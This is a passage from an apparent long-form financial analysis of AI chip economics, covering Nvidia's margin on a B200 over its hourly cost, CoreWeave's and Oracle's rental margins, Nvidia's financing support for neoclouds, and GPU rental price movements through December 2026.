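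hourly cost = (chip price × k) / (8,760 × T) + W × PUE × e + o

Here k is a multiplier of 1.5 that covers the network, the building and the rest of the server, and T is a service life of four years, or 35,040 hours. W is the chip's power draw of 1 kilowatt. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is 1.3, so the data center draws 30% more electricity than its computers. Electricity costs e = $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and o = $0.25 an hour covers staff, maintenance and other operations. The model has no price for the B200, so the calculation below uses $35,000. The second column of costs replaces that price with the production cost and keeps everything else the same.

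| Cost per hour | Chip at $35,000 | Chip at $6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $1.00 | $0.18 |
| Other equipment and building | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Power | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Operations | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total (before rounding) | $1.85 | $1.04 |

Nvidia's margin of $28,600 per chip, spread over 35,040 hours, adds about 82 cents to the hourly cost. That margin is 82% of the chip's price but 44% of the hourly cost, because the hourly cost also includes expenses that don't depend on the chip's price.

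The other equipment has to stay at $17,500 in the second column because racks, cables and buildings don't get cheaper when the chip does. Multiplying the production cost by 1.5 instead would give an hourly total of $0.63 and wrongly make the chip margin look like two thirds of the cost. Some of the $17,500 also goes to Nvidia, for networking and other processors. Every $1,000 of Nvidia margin in that sum adds about 3 cents an hour, so 82 cents is probably a low estimate of what Nvidia earns from the whole machine.

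The 82-cent chip margin falls to 67 cents if the chip sells for $30,000 and rises to 96 cents if it sells for $40,000. Service life matters more. If the machine lasts six years, the total falls to $1.35 an hour and the chip margin to 54 cents, or 40% of the total. Interest would raise both totals.

The B200 also costs less than newer hardware would have in 2026. In the same model, a GB300, a later Blackwell product with more memory, costs $55,000, or $2.75 an hour. Matsuoka compares chips by the cost of moving data out of memory, because this step usually limits how fast a chip generates text. By this measure, the GB300 costs 17.4 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes) and the B200, at $35,000, costs 11.7 cents. A paid-off H100 costs only 5.4 cents, since the remaining expenses are power and operations.

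The B200 will eventually be in the same position. In the model, the machine is paid off after four years, and an hour then costs 35 cents.

### Idle hours

The $1.85 assumes that the cloud sells every hour of the chip's life. Dividing by the share that it actually sells gives:

| Share of hours sold | Cost per hour sold | Of which chip margin | Cost with the chip at $6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.85 | $0.82 | $1.04 |
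| 90% | $2.06 | $0.91 | $1.15 |
| 80% | $2.32 | $1.02 | $1.30 |
| 60% | $3.09 | $1.36 | $1.73 |
| 40% | $4.63 | $2.04 | $2.59 |

The chip margin is 44% of the cost in every row, but the dollar amount per hour sold rises as utilization falls. A cloud that sells 60% of its hours needs $1.36 from each hour sold to recover Nvidia's margin. That is more than the total hourly cost of a fully used machine whose chip sold at production cost. Idle chips draw less power, but that would change little because power is only 10 cents of the $1.85.

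Low use can therefore cost a customer more than the chip vendor's margin does. If Nvidia sold the chip at production cost but the cloud sold only half its hours, each hour sold would cost $2.07, more than an hour on a full-price machine that was always in use. The effect is even larger for AI companies that sell text rather than hours, because a rented chip can be running but lightly loaded. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chip was.

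### Why nobody could buy at production cost

The $1.04 figure is an accounting benchmark for measuring how much of the cost is margin. Customers couldn't get that price even if Nvidia chose to charge less or faced more competition.

The chip's price also has to cover its design. If the B200 carried a share of operating expenses in proportion to its price, each chip would need to bring in about $2,800 more, raising the break-even price to about $9,200 and the hourly cost to $1.12. Removing the remaining margin would then save 74 cents an hour, or 40% of the original $1.85, instead of 44%.

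Production cost also leaves out the risks a chip vendor takes. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory in July 2026 and had committed to buying far more from its suppliers. If export rules or a weaker market leave it with chips it can't sell, it bears the loss, as it did with the H20. A company that sold everything at production cost would have no profits to cover such losses.

Even if Nvidia cut the price to $6,400, cloud customers wouldn't get the full saving right away. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028. Until then, as in the fixed-capacity example, the price cut would mostly shift the scarcity rent from Nvidia to the companies that buy its chips.

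### The suppliers have margins too

The $6,400 includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, so it too is higher than the bare cost of making a B200. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the memory.

Memory rose from 52% of chip designers' spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and count processors, packaging, memory and smaller parts, including memory lost in failed packages. Counted the same way, memory makes up about 57% of the cost of a B200 rather than 45%. The difference in counting may also explain why Matsuoka puts memory at only 40% to 50% of an accelerator's parts cost.

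Memory's rising share of spending doesn't prove that memory makers were earning higher margins, because designers were putting much more memory in each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the B300, the version of Blackwell that dominated production by late 2025, has 288. That helps explain why Nvidia's spending on high-bandwidth memory nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market roughly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. US limits on memory exports to China, which took effect in December 2024, also left more of the supply for American designers.

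By then, high-bandwidth memory had also become harder to get than advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to around 85% for the rest of 2025. Meanwhile, the share of the world's high-bandwidth memory output they bought rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. They used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced processor capacity.

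Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that manufacturers moved most of their production toward high-bandwidth memory and server products. Major new factories won't open until 2027 or 2028.

### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia's forecast is the clearest sign that memory makers are now taking more of the money. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress lowered the company's margin expectations because memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were heading higher. She forecast a gross margin of 74% for the quarter to October, a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, and 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year. The October quarter was slightly better than forecast, and in November Nvidia kept its January forecast.

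Nvidia can't easily charge more for orders whose price it has already agreed, so for now it is paying the higher component costs itself (박, 2026, *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*). New orders will carry higher prices, and Kress said in August that the increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027.

Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that server builders told Microsoft, Google and Oracle that prices of systems with Nvidia's chips would rise by more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027 and depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory. Nvidia didn't comment. These are prices for whole servers, and the builders also buy memory, so the increases don't show exactly how much more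 Nvidia will charge.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the January quarter, up from $115.8 billion the quarter before, but the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. At the middle of its forecast margin range, its cost of sales per week would rise 18%, from $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion, while its gross profit per week would stay at about $6.6 billion. Revenue would therefore grow by just enough to cover the extra cost. Part of the cost increase could come from the new Vera Rubin systems rather than from memory prices, since Nvidia is selling more of them each quarter.

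After that, a lower percentage margin won't necessarily mean that Nvidia earns less on each chip. If a product that sells for $100 costs $25.20 to produce, as in the October quarter, a 25% increase would raise that cost to $31.50. To earn a 72.5% margin, the middle of its forecast for fiscal 2028, Nvidia would then have to charge about $114.50. The price would rise by $14.50 and the cost by $6.30, a pass-through rate of about 2.3, and gross profit per unit would rise from $74.80 to about $83.

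In this example, a margin of 72.5% means that Nvidia is absorbing some of the cost increase if its costs rise by less than about 13%, and that its prices are rising by more dollars than its costs if they rise by more than that. Nvidia hasn't said how much its unit costs will rise, and a change in the mix of products would alter the numbers. Still, its forecast of a partial recovery in the margin and the reported server price increases make it unlikely that Nvidia will keep absorbing most of the increase after January.

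Nvidia is also signing longer contracts to protect its supply. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and 박 reports that multi-year memory purchases were the main cause. The total also covers other components and manufacturing capacity, so not all of the extra $111 billion will go to memory makers. If memory gets cheaper before the contracts end, whether Nvidia benefits will depend on their terms.

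For a cloud, a 15% increase on a $35,000 chip would add 15 cents to the hourly cost, and a 15% increase on the full $52,500 in the model would add 22 cents. The total would rise from $1.85 to between $2.00 and $2.08. Only buyers of new machines pay the increase. A cloud that bought its B200s earlier still has an hourly cost of $1.85, and if higher prices slow new construction, it may be able to charge more for the same machines.

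## CoreWeave and Oracle: renting out Nvidia hardware

CoreWeave and Oracle both rent out Nvidia chips at scale, and their results show roughly how much this business keeps after paying Nvidia's prices. CoreWeave is a neocloud that went public in 2025 and depends heavily on borrowed money. Oracle is an established software company that added AI rentals to its far more profitable existing business.

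### What CoreWeave has left

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its operating income was $207 million, or 6% of revenue, compared with 67% for Nvidia. Interest expense was $846 million (23%), and its net loss was $709 million (19%).

More than half of CoreWeave's operating expenses are depreciation, which spreads the purchase price of equipment over its service life. For the quarter to June, CoreWeave (2026) reported:

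| Quarter to June 2026 | $ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,575 | 100% |
| Depreciation and amortization | 1,393 | 54% |
| Other operating expenses | 1,231 | 48% |
| Operating loss | 49 | 2% |
| Net interest | 640 | 25% |
| Net loss | 626 | 24% |

The net loss also takes in $125 million of other income and $62 million of tax.

Gross margin is a poor guide to the profitability of a business like this. CoreWeave's "cost of revenue" in the June quarter was $879 million, which implies a gross margin of 66%. But depreciation alone was more than $879 million, so CoreWeave must book much of it elsewhere, most likely under "technology and infrastructure", which came to $1,507 million. Subtracting both items from revenue leaves $189 million, or 7%, before sales and administration costs.

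The share of CoreWeave's revenue that ends up as Nvidia's margin can only be estimated. In the B200 example, the chip margin was $28,600 of the $52,500 cost of the chip and its share of other equipment, or 54%. If the same share held for everything CoreWeave depreciates and borrows against, Nvidia's margin would have accounted for about 43% of the June quarter's revenue, 29 points through depreciation and 14 through interest. The estimate is rough because CoreWeave also owns older chips and leases many of its buildings, whereas the example includes buildings in the $52,500.

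That 43% is larger than CoreWeave's net loss, but cheaper GPUs wouldn't necessarily have made the company profitable, because its competitors would have paid less too and rents would eventually have fallen.

CoreWeave's management expects growth to improve the results. Chief executive Michael Intrator said the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay, had reached double digits a quarter ahead of plan. But interest expense has grown about as fast as revenue. It was also 23% of revenue in the September quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave's forecasts imply 21% to 25% for the last quarter of 2026. The company plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings this year, about three times its expected revenue, so it has to keep raising money.

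### Interest on the hardware margin

The B200's hourly cost of $1.85 left out the cost of money. Suppose a cloud borrows the full $52,500 and repays it in equal yearly installments over four years at 10% interest:

yearly payment = 52,500 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−4) = $16,562

Spread over 8,760 hours, that is $1.89 an hour, compared with $1.50 without interest. Power and operations add 35 cents in both cases, so interest raises the total from $1.85 to $2.24.

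The loan also covers Nvidia's margin, so interest raises the margin's part of the hourly cost from 82 cents to about $1.03. Lenders, not Nvidia, receive the extra 21 cents, but the cloud would not have needed that part of the loan if Nvidia had sold the chip at its production cost.

CoreWeave borrows at a wide range of interest rates. Its debt rose from $35.1 billion to $46.9 billion during the September quarter, and its net interest for the quarter equals about 8% a year on the average of those two figures. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that early talks on a new loan point to a yield of 7% to 7.5%. That is about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds, which are bonds from borrowers that rating agencies consider risky. CoreWeave will tie the new loan to customer contracts, so lenders can rely on the customers'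 payments as well as on CoreWeave. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds have recently yielded more than 16%.

The same B200 at several interest rates, in dollars per hour with every hour sold:

| Interest rate | Total, four-year life | Of which chip margin | Total, six-year life | Of which chip margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
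| None | $1.85 | $0.82 | $1.35 | $0.54 |
| 5% | $2.04 | $0.92 | $1.53 | $0.64 |
| 7.25% | $2.13 | $0.97 | $1.62 | $0.69 |
| 10% | $2.24 | $1.03 | $1.73 | $0.75 |
| 15% | $2.45 | $1.14 | $1.94 | $0.86 |

Over four years, a cloud that borrows at 15% needs 41 cents more per hour than one that borrows at 5%. It can't simply add the difference to its price, because customers can rent from a hyperscaler instead. Unlike Nvidia's margin, which every provider pays, this extra cost comes mostly out of the weaker borrower's profits.

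CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, has ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Wheatley reports that most of CoreWeave's capital in 2027 will come from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. At the end of June, the company held $9.7 billion of deferred revenue, mostly payments for computing it had not yet delivered. It expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November report.

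Prepayment works like a loan from the customer. If customers prepaid half the cost of the B200 machine, the cloud would save about 20 cents an hour in interest at 10%. The customers would give up the use of that money, so they would be financing part of Nvidia's margin even if their hourly rent stayed the same.

### How long a GPU lasts

At 10% interest, extending the hardware's life from four years to six lowers the hourly cost by 51 cents, more than the 39 cents that interest adds over four years. Estimates of service life differ. In *TPUv7*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) put the useful and economic life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. Oracle used a six-year project to show investors what its AI business could earn.

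Owners will keep a GPU running after newer chips have made it unattractive as long as its rent exceeds the 35 cents an hour for power and operations, unless its space and electricity have a better use. But the rent in the fifth and sixth years may not be enough to finish paying for the machine. A cloud that finances the $52,500 purchase with a six-year loan at 10% still owes about $20,900, or 40% of the price, after four years. If the rent collapses then, the cloud has to repay that balance from other income.

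On CoreWeave's August 2026 earnings call, Intrator said that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). That is good evidence of a long useful life for chips that were old in 2026, when computing was scarce, but weaker evidence for the chips clouds are buying now, which will be old in 2030 or later and may face a much larger supply of newer machines. Intrator also has an interest in persuading lenders that chips last, since they will accept longer loans if they expect the chips to hold their value.

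The assumed useful life of equipment also changes reported profits without changing any cash payment. If CoreWeave's accounts assumed six years for all its equipment and the true figure were four, using four would have raised depreciation in the June quarter by 50%, or about $700 million, and the operating loss would have been 29% of revenue instead of 2%. Some of CoreWeave's equipment will outlast its chips, so the real effect would be smaller, but a single-digit operating margin leaves little room for it.

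Leasing buildings is a further problem for neoclouds. Patel and colleagues note that a large data center lease typically runs for 15 years or more, and that the building takes about eight years to pay for itself. A neocloud that signs such a lease has to fill the building with at least three generations of GPUs, and the landlord has to trust it to stay in business throughout.

### Oracle's 14%

In October 2025, The Information reported, based on internal documents, that Oracle had earned a gross margin of 14% on renting out servers with Nvidia chips in the three months to August. Oracle's overall gross margin was close to 70%. Sun (2025) reports that the rentals brought in about $900 million of revenue and $125 million of gross profit that quarter. Over the year, their margin averaged about 16%, ranging from less than 10% to slightly more than 20%, while sales nearly tripled.

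Oracle's true margin may have been lower than 14%. Parameter, a financial news site, writes that depreciation could take off another 7 percentage points. That would leave Oracle about 7 cents of each rental dollar, close to CoreWeave's 7% in the June 2026 quarter after all infrastructure costs. Oracle also lost considerable sums on small rentals of both new and older chips, according to Techzine's *Cloud costs put pressure on Oracle shares*. These losses are consistent with the effect of idle hours, which a provider with only a few chips of each type must spread over fewer customers.

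In the B200 example, a cloud with an hourly cost of $1.85 would charge $2.15 to earn a 14% gross margin. If it borrows at 5%, its full cost is $2.04, which leaves 11 cents to pay for sales, administration and software development. If it borrows at 10%, it loses 9 cents on every hour.

Oracle responded about a week after the report. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts that the AI data center business would eventually earn a gross margin of 30% to 40%, according to Gardizy's *Oracle Assures Investors on AI Cloud Margins*. This is compatible with the leaked 14% because Magouyrk was describing a later stage of the business. A fast-growing cloud bears the cost of new data centers before customers fill them, which lowers its margin until growth slows.

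Oracle supported the forecast with the example of a six-year project with $60 billion in revenue and a gross margin of up to 35% (Deep News, *Oracle Anticipates 35% Gross Margin on AI Infrastructure*, 2025). At 35%, the project would cost $39 billion and leave $21 billion of gross profit, from which Oracle would have to pay interest. If $30 billion of the costs were equipment bought with a 6% loan, interest over the six years would be about $6.6 billion, nearly a third of the gross profit. Unless the customer has committed to pay for all six years, the projected margin also depends on the hardware earning its full rent for that long.

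Even a 35% gross margin on renting out Nvidia's chips would be about half of Oracle's overall gross margin. Nvidia's own gross margin is above 70%, and its customers take on the debt and the risk that the chips become outdated.

### How Nvidia helps smaller clouds pay

Neoclouds keep little of their revenue and borrow heavily, so some can afford Nvidia's newest systems only with Nvidia's help, which takes several forms.

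Nvidia buys shares in neoclouds that rent out its hardware. Patel and colleagues list CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale among those it has invested in. New equity also makes it easier for a company to borrow, because the company doesn't have to repay shareholders on a schedule and shareholders lose their money before lenders do.

Nvidia also guarantees $118 billion of other companies' obligations. If one of those companies can't pay, Nvidia has to, so a lender or landlord can rely on Nvidia's finances rather than the neocloud's. Patel and colleagues describe the same kind of guarantee from Google, which promised to pay the data center rent of Fluidstack, a neocloud that hosts TPUs, if Fluidstack could not. They believe this became the standard template for financing neoclouds.

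The third way Nvidia helps is by becoming a customer or a tenant. It has committed $102 billion to cloud services and data center leases, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, according to Tunguz. A neocloud that sells computing back to Nvidia can show lenders a reliable source of income. Part of this total is for Nvidia's own research, which needs a great deal of computing.

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a scheme that combined credit support with a share of its customers' revenue. The cloud provider still pays for the hardware upfront, and Nvidia also collects part of the revenue the hardware earns (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model*). Its partners in the scheme include Sharon AI and Firmus. In August, Fortune reported that Nvidia had announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize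 $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure, which would bring in far more outside money.

Nvidia set stricter conditions for its support in November. Colette Kress, now interim chief executive as well as finance chief, said Nvidia would be "disciplined" and "selective". According to Tunguz, it wants operators to come with their own capital and with powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity but no computers yet. Tunguz warns that this could slow the smaller operators and leave Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers.

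The sales figures don't yet show such an effect. The customer group that includes the neoclouds bought 18% more in the October quarter than in the previous one, while hyperscalers bought 23% more. The neoclouds' group also includes industrial and other business customers, and most of those purchases came before the November announcement.

### Whether the support is a price cut

Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia invests in AI laboratories instead of cutting prices because a price cut would lower its gross margin and panic investors. The same argument applies to neoclouds. If a neocloud pays $35,000 for a chip and gets $5,000 of help from Nvidia, it has in effect paid $30,000, but Nvidia still books a $35,000 sale.

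Nvidia's Kress, by contrast, describes the support as developing an ecosystem. When critics accused Nvidia in 2025 of running a circular economy, in which it funds customers who then spend the money on its chips, its finance team issued a detailed response. Patel and colleagues disagree with Nvidia's account, but they also consider the circularity charge misplaced.

The test between the two accounts is whether Nvidia gets fair value for what it provides. Nvidia gives no discount if it buys shares at the price other investors would pay, but if it pays $1.2 billion for shares they would buy for $1 billion, the extra $200 million is a discount. A guarantee is a discount if Nvidia charges less for it than the risk warrants, and a lease is one if Nvidia pays above the market rate or rents computing it has no use for.

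CoreWeave's borrowing rates give an idea of what a guarantee could be worth. Suppose Nvidia's guarantee lowers a neocloud's interest rate from 15% to 7.25%, roughly the gap between CoreWeave's junk bonds and its planned loan. That saves the neocloud 32 cents an hour on a B200 over four years. To save it as much by cutting the chip's price, Nvidia would have to take off about $8,000, which would reduce its gross margin on the chip from 82% to 76%. With the guarantee, Nvidia books the full price and keeps the 82% margin.

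The guarantee is probably also cheaper for Nvidia. The price cut would cost it $8,000 every time. If there were a 10% chance that the neocloud failed and Nvidia had to cover half of the $52,500, its expected loss would be $2,625. But neoclouds are most likely to fail when demand for computing drops, so Nvidia would have to pay out on many guarantees just as its chip sales were falling. A price cut carries no such risk, which is one reason to treat the two as different even when the customer saves the same amount.

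A guarantee also lets Nvidia choose who benefits. A 1% price cut for all data center customers would have cost it about $1.1 billion in the October quarter, and $600 million of that would have gone to hyperscalers, which don't need the help. Helping only the buyers who couldn't otherwise pay costs less and lets Nvidia avoid lowering its price for everyone else.

Revenue sharing has the opposite effect. If a cloud rents out the B200 for $2.45 an hour, an illustrative 13% share gives Nvidia 32 cents, as much as the cloud saved from the lower interest rate. Any such share raises the total that Nvidia earns from a machine, and the amount grows if rents go up. In a shortage, this lets Nvidia collect part of the scarcity rent without raising its chip prices. If rents fall, Nvidia's share shrinks too, but the cloud still has the same loan to repay.

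The guarantees look most like a price cut. The share purchases look least like one, unless Nvidia overpays, and revenue sharing can cancel the discount entirely. The overall discount depends on fees and share prices that Nvidia and its customers mostly keep private.

Renters could gain from the support even if it includes no discount, because some neoclouds could not have built without it. The stricter conditions from November would reduce that benefit if they led smaller operators to build less.

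### Rival chips in Nvidia-backed clouds

Nvidia's support may also affect which chips customers can rent. Patel and colleagues claim that the neoclouds Nvidia has invested in have a strong incentive to keep competing technology out of their data centers. They describe Google's TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even Arista's network switches as off limits. In their view, this left a gap in the market for hosting TPUs, which Fluidstack and former cryptocurrency miners filled.

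Patel and colleagues' claim is about incentives, and they cite no contract that forbids rival chips. Nvidia wouldn't need one, because when GPUs are scarce, a neocloud that fears losing its place in the queue for the next generation already has reason to stick with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues expected neoclouds to have to choose between the growing business of hosting TPUs and a good allocation of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

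Neoclouds may also stock only Nvidia's chips for more ordinary reasons. Their customers' software already runs on Nvidia's GPUs, and a small provider that stocks two kinds of chip risks having idle machines of both. A neocloud without Nvidia's backing might make the same choice. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing neoclouds of similar size and clientele with and without that backing, but the sector is so young that few such pairs exist.

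If the incentive is real, Nvidia gets more from its support, because a guarantee that keeps TPUs out of a data center protects the price of every GPU sold there. The November conditions would then also have a downside for Nvidia, because a neocloud that has to find its own building and capital is less obligated to Nvidia and has more reason to consider an offer from Google to guarantee its rent.

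## GPU rental prices, October 2025 to December 2026

GPU rents changed quickly between October 2025 and December 2026, while Nvidia's gross margin rose only from about 73% to 75%. A one-year contract for an H100 cost about $1.70 an hour at the start of the period and $2.35 in March 2026. The rental price of the newer B200 more than doubled during March and April, kept rising into the autumn and began to fall in November. This suggests that clouds were not simply passing Nvidia's markup on to customers, since rents should then have been about as steady as the markup.

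### On-demand, spot and contract prices

An on-demand customer rents by the hour and can stop at any time. A spot, or interruptible, rental usually costs less because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. News reports also use "spot" for any short-term price. A contract customer commits to a number of chips for months or years at a negotiated price and often pays part of it in advance.

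Providers of on-demand computing set fixed prices and seldom change them, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When demand rises, their machines fill up first, and they raise prices only once they expect the machines to stay full. On-demand prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump, so the share of machines in use is a better early signal of rising demand than the price.

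Contract prices move sooner. One-year prices react quickly to a shortage because the buyers are mostly smaller AI companies, joined by large ones that have run out of capacity elsewhere. AI laboratories dominate contracts of four or five years, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. Buyers don't always get a discount for committing longer. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a forward curve, a set of expected future on-demand prices, from the data company Silicon Data. It showed some companies paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure chips for later.

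### How the indexes work

SemiAnalysis bases its contract prices on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers. It publishes the range covering the middle half of the answers and checks it against completed deals, including some it arranged itself. The H100 prices of $1.70 and $2.35 are the midpoints of the ranges for October 2025 ($1.45 to $1.95) and March 2026 ($2.00 to $2.70). These ranges don't overlap, so ordinary variation between contracts doesn't explain the increase.

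The firm also publishes an hourly index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite is an average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, weighted toward hyperscalers. It excludes implausible jumps and uses a provider's last price if an update is missing. For the H100, it also includes the survey.

The composite barely reflected the shortage. It stood at $2.84 for the H100 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, while the survey midpoint rose by 38%. The composite's heavy weighting of hyperscalers' prices, which change slowly, probably explains much of the difference. By February, providers had no on-demand H100s left, so a customer who saw a price of about $2.80 could not have rented one at that price.

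Ornn, a GPU rental platform, builds its index from the prices of completed deals. S&P Global's Platts division, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, launched daily GPU prices on December 1, 2026 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). For each of four Nvidia chips, Platts quotes on-demand and interruptible prices, both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, for 16 prices in all. The usefulness of these prices will depend on whether clouds and traders adopt them.

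The indexes can disagree widely. Ornn's B200 price rose 83% between late April and late November 2026. Silicon Data found that short-term B200 rents rose 28% between May and November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A few weeks' difference in starting dates can hardly explain the whole gap, so the two firms are probably tracking different kinds of deals. The direction and timing of a price change are more reliable than the level of any one index.

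### Why the same GPU has such different prices

SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s. That was roughly three to six times Ornn's price for the same chip, which was between $2.31 and $4.95 that spring.

Part of the price gap reflects the storage, security controls, support and fast connections to the customer's other software that come with a hyperscaler's GPU. The cheapest offers are often single machines with slower networks or weaker guarantees. A company that already keeps its data in Amazon's cloud would also have to move it to use a cheaper provider, and may have to pay Amazon to do so. That gives the hyperscaler some market power over existing customers, which a small neocloud doesn't have.

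Flexibility is also expensive to provide, because customers can leave at any hour and the GPUs may then sit idle. In the B200 example, a cloud that sells only 40% of its hours needs $4.63 per hour sold instead of $1.85.

The rest of the gap may not exist in practice, because list prices are often negotiable. Large customers who commit to spending a certain amount get discounts that the cloud keeps private, so the list price applies mainly to small or occasional customers, who have the least bargaining power.

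List prices also don't reflect changes in the other terms of a deal. During the shortage, clouds could insist on longer contracts, larger prepayments and start dates that suited them. Suppose a customer prepays 20% of a five-year contract and the cloud credits the money evenly over the term. If the cloud borrows at 15%, it saves interest worth about 7.5% of the contract price.

### The shortage and the November fall

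Demand for GPUs grew faster than the new supply, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth in demand to AI coding agents, popular open models, and image and video generation. AI laboratories renewed their old H100 contracts, some at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so few of those chips came back to the market. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

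Rental prices for the B200 rose fastest. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 index went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that the B200's premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. He also found that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 prices. This fits with demand driving prices, but releases were frequent enough that some would have coincided with jumps by chance.

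Amazon's prepaid rate for the H100 rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. Prices for newer chips peaked in October and November, then fell. The table uses Ornn's late-November price levels, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in the same report.

| Price per GPU-hour | Start | End | Change |
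|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (late April) | +114% |
| H100, Amazon prepaid | $5.19 (August) | $5.97 (October) | +15% |
| B300, Ornn index | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 (late November) | −24% |
| B200, Ornn index | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 (late November) | −9% |
| H200, Ornn index | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 (late November) | −16% |

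In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Multi-year rental rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of that reporting in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, said he had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent.

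The newest figures show a smaller drop. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Prices across many contracts should fall less than prices in the cheapest recent deals, so a 10% drop is probably closer to typical and a 30% to 40% drop is probably closer to the extreme.

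SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in prices to new supply. For most of 2026, five-year contracts absorbed nearly all new chips, and there were few shorter deals. Then several sources of capacity appeared at once. An Nvidia programme called AICP, whose partners include Firmus and SharonAI, is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. By SemiAnalysis' conversion rate, that can power roughly 290,000 GB300s. New US export rules put about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented back on the market. SpaceX, which also rents out computing, is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer part of it on short terms. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, which is enough to lower prices before the machines are running.

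Weaker demand may also have contributed. According to 财联社's summary, higher financing costs and delays in building data centers made AI companies less eager for Nvidia's chips. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says rents are falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast networks, and still rising for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so he benefits if customers believe that, but the company is also looking for GB300s that are already running to rent for its own Grok models.

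### Was it Nvidia's markup?

A cloud that owns a B200 has already paid Nvidia's margin on it, so if the cloud later raises the rent on that chip, it isn't passing on a higher Nvidia markup.

Any higher markup on newer machines is far too small to explain the rise in rents. If production costs stay the same, a rise in gross margin from 73% to 75% raises the price by about 8%. On a $35,000 chip that is about $2,800, or 8 cents an hour over four years. The B200's rent rose by $2.64 an hour between early March and late April. For a higher chip price to account for that increase over the same four years, Nvidia would have had to charge about $92,500 more per chip.

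The November fall in rents also fits badly with pass-through, because it came just as server builders were warning customers that Nvidia systems would cost over 15% more in 2027. If anything, rents may now influence chip prices, because clouds that earn less from each GPU may order fewer. The Japanese bank Mizuho has estimated that if Nvidia cut prices by 4% to 13%, Nvidia's earnings per share in fiscal 2029 would fall by 6% to 18%, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

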